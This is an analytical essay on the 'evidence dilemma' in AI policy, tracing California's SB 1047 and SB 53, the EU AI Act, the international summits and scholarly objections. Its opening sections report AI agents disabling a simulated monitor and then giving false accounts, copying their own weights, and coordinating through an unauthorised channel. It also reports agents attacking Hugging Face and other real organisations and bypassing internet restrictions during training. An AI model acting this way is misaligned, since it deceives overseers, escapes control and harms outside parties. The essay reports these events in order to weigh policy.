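### Loss of control: hints in the laboratory, then a real attack

Both editions concluded that the AI systems of their day could not escape human control, but the number of warning signs changed. In 2025 the main warning sign was an outside evaluation of o1, which found that the model had the basic abilities for simple "scheming", or pursuing a goal by evading oversight.

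The 2026 edition reported more evidence on loss of control. In one laboratory study, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In the same study, a model copied to a new server what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights. But models still could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and failed on long tasks. Bengio and colleagues judged that models that behaved like this usually failed in basic ways or were detected.

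The International AI Safety Report listed three conditions for a serious loss of control. An AI system would need the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and a setting that gave it the opportunity to do so. An incident five months after the report's publication provided some evidence on all three.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. The agents were being tested on their hacking abilities, and Hugging Face was not a permitted target. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

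METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

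The incident does not meet either edition's definition of loss of control, since OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. A sceptic can add that the test encouraged the agents to hack, and that the failure was in containment, which is an ordinary engineering problem. The agents appear to have been pursuing a higher score, which partly supports this view. Researchers had already documented this kind of behaviour, called "reward hacking", in which a system finds unintended shortcuts to a good result.

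The same facts also support a more worried reading. Hundreds of agents cooperated outside the laboratory in something nobody had asked them to do. They attacked another company's computers for the sake of a test score, which shows that an ordinary goal can lead to harmful behaviour without any wish to escape. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible only a week after the attack ended, when Hugging Face had already made it public. That delay is also troubling, because an early warning system is of little use if it depends on the victim.

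Other cases make the sceptic's reading less convincing. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Harmful software that one model released ran on 15 outside systems. The company disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. The immediate cause was again human error in setting up a test, but two leading companies had now made similar errors.

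Controlled tests give a better idea of how often agents overstep. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. The rate seems to vary widely between models. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. Researchers design such tests to draw out bad behaviour, and test conditions differ from normal use, so the figures don't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. They do suggest that the newer model was worse in this respect.

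These incidents also complicate the earlier cost comparison, which assumed that a government loses nothing while it waits and gathers evidence. Tests of dangerous abilities are meant to provide evidence before harm occurs, but these tests caused harm themselves. Such tests also cost more to run safely as models become more capable.

### What the companies paused

Both companies stopped some of their work after the summer's incidents. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It added in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run had stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber tests by outside evaluators and suspended its riskier training environments for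 several weeks.

OpenAI's restart did not go smoothly. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. By the end of the month, OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

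The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed a problem is the best example here of a company acting before harm reached the public. The August pauses came after outsiders had suffered break-ins. The companies made all of these decisions themselves, and OpenAI would also decide for itself when to resume training, which it said it would do once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

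A sceptic can take the pauses as a sign that companies respond to evidence without being forced to, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. But the new incident on 20 September came little more than three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, so the new safeguards either did not cover this kind of behaviour or did not work well enough. A late response helps only if it prevents a good share of the remaining harm, and this one left an obvious gap.

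### How late the evidence came

A partial laboratory answer about biology took about a year. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign about two months after noticing it, and METR took about six weeks to publish its account of the Hugging Face attack. Evidence came fastest where somebody had already suffered harm, because an incident leaves records to examine and puts pressure on people to explain it. An experiment on a harm that has not happened first needs funding, volunteers and permission.

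This mostly supports the premise that evidence lags behind capability, although researchers had seen AI systems evade oversight in laboratories well before July 2026. Governments therefore had some evidence, but the attack happened before they had enough to tell whether the behaviour would matter outside the laboratory.

| | Biological attacks | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 report | AI plans rated above experts' plans 72% of the time; no published tests of novices in a laboratory | Help with simple and medium tasks; no known autonomous break-in | Systems not capable of it; rudimentary signs of relevant abilities |
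| 2026 report | Models match or beat experts on many tests; evidence on real help "mixed" | AI did 80–90% of the work in one campaign; no fully autonomous attack reported | Still not capable; models evade oversight in some laboratory tests |
| Since then | 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% without completed the central tasks; no known trial with 2026 models | Simulated network attack completed in 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 | About 700 OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face; 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 UK test runs |
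| Before or after harm? | Before any publicly known attack | After, for AI-assisted espionage; before, for the simulated attack | Hints before; strong evidence only after the break-ins |
| What followed | Extra protections on some models, before the trial reported | Accounts closed and targets warned; Astra's full cyber abilities restricted | Pauses in training and testing; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
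| What a sceptic can say | The largest trial found no significant help | A simulation is easier than a defended network | Agents told to hack escaped a badly built test |
| What a worried reader can say | The trial was small, and its models are out of date | Attackers can try again, and many targets are poorly defended | Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, and OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to them |

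## How governments used the framing or set it aside

The International AI Safety Report presents the evidence dilemma as a problem for governments, which have responded in three ways. Some officials quoted it and based arguments on it. Others adopted rules that are consistent with it but don't mention it, in some cases because they had drafted the rules before the report came out in 2025. A few rejected its premise that waiting can do as much harm as acting too soon.

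Only a quotation or citation shows that the report influenced a government, because a legislator who wants AI companies to disclose more may have got the idea from the history of tobacco or from a rival bill. The longest documentary record is in California, where most of the leading American developers are based.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised SB 1047 in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill that replaced it. Before training a model of this size, a developer would have needed safety protocols, protection against hackers and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether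 the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have overseen the rules.

SB 1047 put much of the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill looked only at the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic uses, even outside high-risk settings.

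Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe", but he insisted that any Californian rules rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he wanted an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. His message thus contained both halves of the evidence dilemma four months before the International AI Safety Report named it. He did not cite the Interim Report, which had been out since May.

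Newsom also didn't explain how much evidence would be enough. In the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks", so he apparently set a higher bar for harms that had not yet happened. Senator Scott Wiener's office rejected the suggestion that SB 1047 lacked a basis in empirical evidence. It also mocked the veto message for treating the risks as urgent while calling for caution, and said the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions.

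### From the dilemma to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to work out what California should do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) quoted the key passage on the evidence dilemma at length. It used the 2025 International AI Safety Report as its baseline for what AI could do and which risks had good evidence behind them. Several people worked on both reports. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, had been in Bengio's writing group, as had Deborah Raji. Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers to both, and Bengio reviewed the California draft. This overlap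 helps explain the influence, but it also means that California's use of the framing is not an independent endorsement.

Bommasani and colleagues treated the gap in the evidence as something that policy could reduce, writing that the gaps "motivate our exploration of evidence-generating mechanisms". A government that adopts this reading can first pass rules that make companies and users produce information, so it does not have to choose between acting and waiting straight away.

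They next widened the definition of evidence beyond harms that people had already observed, to include historical comparisons, simulations and tests that try to make AI systems misbehave. They argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. Under this definition, a government can call its policy evidence-based sooner. Other academics dispute whether everything the definition covers should count as evidence.

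Three long historical cases support the argument. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It spread out of his control and disrupted 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had warned of the internet's security weaknesses for years, but by the time it became commercial, its insecure design was hard to change, much as Collingridge would have expected. Tobacco manufacturers confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while paying for statements that stressed uncertainty. Oil companies' own climate models were fairly accurate, but the companies told the public that such projections were speculative.

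The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, estimated that ignoring climate change could cost 5% of world output a year and perhaps as much as 20%, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. On those figures, early action is the better choice even if the estimated harm is several times too high. The Stern Review drew on decades of climate measurements, however, and nobody has comparable figures for AI.

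In all three cases, the people who raised the alarm were right. This selection makes waiting look worse because it leaves out false alarms and early rules that did more harm than good. Bommasani and colleagues added short examples of regulation that worked, such as seat belts and building codes, but these also leave out failures of that kind. Some commenters on the draft similarly complained that the cases described policy successes and not failures. Others thought the comparison was unfair to AI companies, which publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that the companies' motives might differ from those of the tobacco and oil industries.

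The California report began its case for transparency with how little companies were disclosing. An index of 14 major developers had given them average scores of 47% for openness about risks, 31% for openness about what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for openness about how people used their models. The report called for public information on training data, safety practices, security, testing before release and effects after release. It also called for legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, since some companies' terms of service in effect threatened to ban people who found safety flaws.

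They argued that most of this would cost little. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and they lose no advantage by publishing what competitors already know. If so, C, the cost of the measure, is close to zero for disclosure, which is then worth having even if the risks turn out to be small. The claim is weaker for details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, which they thought companies should share only with the government or release after a delay.

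Disclosure covers only what developers know, so the next step was to collect reports of what happens after release. Bommasani and colleagues based their proposal on aviation, medicine and cyber security, where regulators gather reports of accidents, side effects and sometimes near misses. Such a system can pick up harms that nobody predicted, because the regulator does not have to list them in advance. They recommended requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily, initially with a narrow definition of a reportable event. They acknowledged that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with vaccine side effects.

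Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong, which limits how much they help with the evidence dilemma. They are most useful for harms that start small and repeat. To help prevent a single irreversible disaster, they would have to cover near misses.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy ends by considering which companies the rules should cover. A developer can estimate its computing power before training begins, but computing power predicts risk poorly. The report would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look, alongside test results or the number of people affected. It also recommends that officials be able to replace the measure itself as well as change the threshold. This partly answers Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, which had relied on cost and computing power.

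Bommasani and colleagues neither supported nor opposed any particular bill, and they didn't discuss what California should do if the new information revealed a serious danger. The evidence changed while they were writing. In February 2025 Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against misuse for weapons, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4. The June text has new paragraphs on this and on other signs of risk that had appeared since the draft.

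### SB 53 and what lawmakers removed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, three weeks before the 2025 International AI Safety Report came out. The evidence dilemma therefore did not prompt the bill, though the California report influenced its later content. Wiener's office presented the bill as turning the leading developers' voluntary commitments into law.

When the Assembly committee considered the bill on 11 September 2025, its staff analysis quoted both halves of the dilemma, citing the 2025 report directly. The staff applied it to "more speculative risks", such as loss of control and large-scale harm by malicious users, which they distinguished from deepfakes, bias and other harms that had already occurred. The analysis does not show whether the framing changed anyone's vote, and the bill already had wide support, having passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0.

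Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report" in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's opening findings credit the working group by name and repeat some of the group's sentences almost word for word. They do not mention the evidence dilemma or the International AI Safety Report, but they single out AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, three of the four emerging harms that Bengio's team had listed.

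The legislature's version of one borrowed sentence omits third-party evaluations. In the original, Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key ways to increase transparency. Lawmakers had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, one of several changes they made to reduce opposition from industry.

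| Recommendation in the California report | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Publish safety practices | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model |
| Encourage and protect outside evaluation | Those developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments; no compulsory audits |
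| Protect whistleblowers, and consider including contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks; contractors dropped |
| Collect incident reports from developers and users | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; members of the public may report |
| Avoid relying on computing power alone, and keep thresholds adaptable | Covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; a state department recommends updates every year, but only the legislature can make them |

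The state department must consider whether a company can tell in advance if the law covers it, how simple this is to determine and whether outsiders can check. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed these three tests for a good threshold. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. This follows their advice to concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

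The definition of a reportable incident became much narrower. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A "catastrophic risk" has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The only category that doesn't require actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to tell California about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A government trying to avoid reacting too late most needs evidence from near misses like this one.

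The state does get some information earlier. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so outside researchers cannot learn from them. The first annual summary of incidents for the legislature and the governor is due after 1 January 2027, so it is too early to judge how much evidence the law produces.

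SB 53 requires neither evidence of risk nor evidence of safety before release. A company may release a model it considers dangerous if it follows its own framework and does not mislead anyone about the risk. The law gives if-then commitments some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million. But a company can weaken its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

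In the earlier cost example, better warnings were worth nearly five times as much to a government that would otherwise wait as to one that would otherwise act. After the veto, California was waiting, so it was reasonable for the state to want a law that produces evidence. But that gain depends on the state acting once a warning arrives, and SB 53 does not provide for such action. Legislators would have to pass another law, and passing SB 53 took them a year after the veto, even with the governor's support.

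### Two ministers and the Paris summit

The British and French governments presented the 2025 report without using the evidence dilemma. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, wrote a joint foreword, which follows Bengio's. They acknowledged that experts still disagreed about the path and impact of AI, but they called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety".

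On that view, safety and growth go together because people won't use systems they don't trust. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since its users can notice and leave. The argument is weaker for the risks behind the evidence dilemma. A model that helped someone make a weapon might still satisfy all its other users, so the developer would see no drop in trust to alert it to the problem.

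The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, less than two weeks after the report came out. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It commended the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but focused mostly on access, market concentration, jobs and energy use. It did not address how governments should act while the evidence is still incomplete.

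The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. A British government spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. By this account, the declaration dealt too little with risk. Some critics suspected that Britain was following the United States, which the British government denied.

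J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, rejected the framing most clearly in his speech to the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that established companies asking for safety rules might want them to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

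Vance expected a great deal from AI and did not deny that it might advance quickly, but he rejected the idea that acting too early and acting too late deserve similar weight. In the cost example, early action stops being worthwhile once its full cost, including lost products, passes about 2.6 times the price of the measure itself. In effect, Vance claimed that the lost opportunities were far greater than that. The 2025 report does not cover the benefits of AI, so it neither confirms nor refutes his claim. His point about established companies doesn't depend on the size of the risk, and it is one reason SB 53 places its heavier duties only on companies with large revenues.

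In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models. A government update on AI in September 2026 still listed no such bill, although Britain continued to fund the research that one might be based on.

### America, New Delhi and the voluntary accord

The American nominee to Bengio's panel in 2025 came from the Commerce Department, but the United States did not back the 2026 report. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out, saying that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He added that a wider consensus would have been better. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request to explain.

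Washington's refusal to back the report is weak evidence of what it thinks of the report's argument. Washington may have objected to the contents, or it may have wanted to avoid another international project, since it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January. The second explanation is somewhat more likely because backing the report would have committed it to very little.

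Domestic US policy on gathering evidence has been mixed. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned a Commerce Department centre to test the most advanced models for national security risks. This fits the evidence dilemma, though the plan doesn't mention it. In December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States had gone further than the federal government in requiring companies to disclose information, so the order could cut off one source of evidence.

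The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026, two weeks after the second report. The International AI Safety Report's press release included a comment on India's role as host. The comment described risk management as immature and called for work on the evidence gaps "alongside innovation", which is close to California's answer of letting research and deployment go ahead together. It also raised fair access to computing power and data, a concern that hardly features in the dilemma. To a country with little access to advanced AI, a rule that slows the technology down may look like a loss with few benefits.

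The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which was broad and voluntary. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Bengio, speaking for himself, advised governments and companies to prepare for every plausible scenario, a stronger recommendation than the report's rules allow.

By September 2026 the White House was willing to discuss safeguards, though still not legislation. After a summer in which AI agents broke into outside companies, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each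 company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

The timing suggests that the incidents influenced the accord, and no document shows that the evidence dilemma did. The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it includes the outside auditor that California's legislators had dropped. However, it has no penalty for a company that ignores the auditor.

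### Who has to produce the evidence

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, before the evidence dilemma was named. Its rules for general-purpose AI, which have applied since August 2025, are the strictest of those compared here. Every developer must document its models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. A model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

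The Commission can also use other criteria, such as test results or the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to this flexibility as an example for California.

A voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. The chapter also describes the precautionary principle as especially important where scientific data do not yet allow a full assessment. Bengio's team had dropped that principle from its own conclusion six months earlier. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, but this does not show that the dilemma shaped it.

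The EU asks for evidence of safety, but the requirement is weak because developers define acceptable risk themselves and can sell a model without a licence. Crossing the threshold triggers the duties whether or not anyone has found a danger, so the threshold substitutes for evidence of risk.

New York considered a stricter rule before moving towards California's approach. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments, and the amended law relies on disclosure. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

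In 2025, Illinois legislators were considering a bill that would have required developers to publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and undergo an annual outside audit. Bommasani and colleagues mentioned it as a parallel to their own approach. The audits would produce evidence about whether a company keeps its promises, but would not require the company to prove that a model is safe.

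| Measure | What the developer has to do | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Assess the model and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Evidence of safety |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Neither; produces information |
| EU AI Act | Test the model and reduce systemic risks once it crosses a threshold | Evidence of safety, judged mostly by the developer |
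| RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | Publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Neither; produces information |
| Illinois bill, as it stood in 2025 | Publish protocols and undergo an audit every year | Evidence that the company follows its protocols |
| White House accord (2026) | Maintain internal controls and accept an outside auditor | Evidence that controls work, without legal force |

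None of these measures makes a regulator prove that a particular model is dangerous before any duty applies. Newsom's veto message and Vance's speech come closest to that position, but neither is a law. The American measures that survived mostly produce information, and people who disagree about the size of the risk can support them for different reasons. In both California and New York, the main obstacle to agreement was evidence of safety. *California's SB 53*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, calls the Californian law a "pared-down successor" to SB 1047.

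### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with a yearly dialogue where governments discuss the panel's findings. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel summarises research without prescribing policy, but it covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

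The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 described much the same problem as the evidence dilemma, according to Xinhua. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so its agreement with his report is only partly independent. The panel's effect is more likely to come from its audience, because many governments in the General Assembly have no AI safety institute and had no nominee on Bengio's report.

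## Objections to the framing, and replies

Several people who worked on the International AI Safety Report dispute the evidence dilemma or the thinking behind it, among them Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Bengio himself now speaks as though the time for deliberation has passed. Only Bommasani and his co-authors discuss the dilemma by name. The others argue about how much a government should know before it restricts anyone.

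### Calls for evidence as a way to delay

Casper wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in February 2025, just after the 2025 report came out. They cite that report only in passing. They argue against the politicians, investors and academics who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments regulated AI. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had argued that governments should keep existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of older computer systems.

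Casper and his co-authors agree that policy needs evidence. They object to making evidence a condition for the very rules that would produce it.

They argue partly from the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted biased science and told the public that nobody knew enough to act. The three researchers ask readers to guess which of three unattributed quotations is about AI, and it is hard to tell. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from Lofgren's letter.

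People ask for proof when they have something to hide, but also when they have good reason to doubt. Tobacco companies denied evidence they had, whereas Lofgren's group said that the evidence did not exist, which was not far from the 2025 report's own view that evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks was only emerging. A demand for evidence can also protect people. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, began asking the company that wanted to sell thalidomide for better safety data. Her persistence kept the drug off the American market, while elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. However, a high standard of evidence delays the product in the case of medicines, while for AI in most countries it delays the regulation.

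The three researchers' better argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison with tobacco, is that the existing evidence on AI is a skewed sample. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users, and the company fixed the problems without ever publishing an account of their causes. Researchers know more about crude prejudice in a chatbot's answers than about subtler associations, because crude prejudice is easier to measure. A long safe record can mislead too, as when nine successful flights of the space shuttle Challenger made engineers less attentive to warnings before the tenth. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the people who study AI.

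Companies also have a legal reason not to look for dangers. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a possible defect may reappear in court, so a company with no duty to record dangers faces less legal risk if nobody writes them down. If that is right, a government that waits for evidence cannot assume that it will emerge without intervention. The chance of a timely warning, which the earlier cost comparison took as given, depends partly on the rules already in force.

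Casper and colleagues then separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what a company may do with its systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how the company operates, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on a packet. They accept that poor understanding may be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 process goals and compare seven jurisdictions as of February 2025.

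| Goal | Fully in place | Partly in place |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute that studies and tests AI | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | None |
| Registration of the most advanced systems | China, EU, South Korea | None |
| Documents on a system's intended use and scale | EU | China, South Korea |
| Internal risk assessments | EU, South Korea | China |
| Independent risk assessments | None | China, EU, South Korea |
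| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | China, South Korea |
| Monitoring reports after release | EU | None |
| Documents on security measures | EU | China |
| Documents on computing power | None | EU |
| Documents on shutdown procedures | None | EU |
| Access to all these documents for the public and the authorities | None | China, EU, South Korea |
| Power for courts to compare rival companies' documents | None | None |
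| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | None |
| Incident reporting | EU | None |

The EU had nine of the 15 measures fully in place and five partly in place. China had three fully and six partly in place, and had proposed one more partial measure. South Korea had three fully and five partly in place. Canada, the UK and the US each had one, an AI institute. Brazil had enacted none, though its proposals would have covered six at least in part.

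The tally counts rules, not the evidence they yield. Britain scores the same as Canada, although Britain's institute has since produced some of the most useful public test results on hacking. The American score also predates California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover several of the goals for companies operating in those states.

Industry can object that 15 duties add up. The three researchers reply that process rules cost far less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do some of the most expensive things on the list. Another objection is that disclosure leads to tougher rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how democratic decisions should work. That is a good answer for registration or incident reports, but it is less convincing for the goal that no jurisdiction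 had adopted. If courts could compare one company's safety documents with its rivals', the common practice of the largest companies could become a legal standard, which comes close to a substantive rule, and a small developer with an unusual but safe method might lose its case.

The remaining objection is a serious one against anyone who quotes only the half of the dilemma about acting too early. It barely weakens the dilemma itself, since Bengio's team gave the dangers of waiting equal space. It also doesn't settle the hardest decisions, such as whether to halt a training run or forbid a release. These are substantive measures, and Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a fair reason to hold off on them.

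### Damage from acting on speculation

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, worry more about the opposite mistake. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay responds more to a worldview they call "AI as impending superintelligence" than to the report, which they had both worked on.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and further research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade reflects a different kind of uncertainty, which more observation is unlikely to remove. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against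 its makers' intentions with disastrous results, in the same class as the asteroid, and consider it by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

The comparison leaves out the timing. Astronomers knew the date of the possible impact seven years ahead and needed only a couple of months to rule it out, so they lost nothing by gathering evidence first. Nobody knows when catastrophic misalignment might happen or how long the research would take.

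The essay also criticises calculations that compare early action with waiting. An insurer can price car accidents because there have been many of them, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. There is no record of events similar to an AI catastrophe and no precise model of one, so forecasters' estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even the direction of a policy's effect may be unknown. They are right that no such calculation can tell a minister what to do, but a minister who refuses to estimate the risk still ends up treating it as either large enough to act on or too small to bother with.

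Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about freedom that has no counterpart in the report. They say a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that making developers apply for a licence needs more justification than spending public money on defences. On this view, an early measure may be illegitimate, as well as ineffective or unnecessary, whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

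They then describe a dilemma of their own. If AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence, it makes sense to keep it in a few closely watched hands. If AI is a technology like electricity, the main dangers come from people and organisations that use it for their own ends, and concentrating it makes those dangers worse. Open models help in the second case but could be disastrous in the first. Compromise doesn't help much because the remedy for each danger makes the other worse. This dilemma shows one way that early interventions may be "even harmful", as the 2026 report warns.

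Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that it does less damage. Many such measures would help under either picture, including early warning systems, legal protection for researchers, more technical expertise in government and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce the uncertainty directly. They call for research on how attackers actually use AI, because the main incident database draws on news reports and so reflects what the media choose to cover. They want sceptics and people worried about AI to design studies together. They also think governments should judge every AI policy partly by its effect on evidence. For example, open models have the advantage that outsiders can study them, while closed models are easier to monitor in use.

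"AI as Normal Technology" opposes what it calls nonproliferation, such as licences to build powerful models or bans on open ones. It argues that the knowledge to build them is already widespread, and that when a market relies on a few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can harm many users. Similarly, when most computers ran Microsoft Windows, one worm could infect a great many of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a system which takes instructions too literally will fail in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusts it with important ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents failed a test by attacking a real company while taking it. This casts some doubt on the prediction, because the harm occurred at the stage that was supposed to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the agents escaped because of poor containment, and that better ordinary security is what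 their essay recommends.

The advice on open models has a weakness that is clear even without an incident. The advice is that governments should pursue openness cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently. But nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so governments may be unable to change course on this measure.

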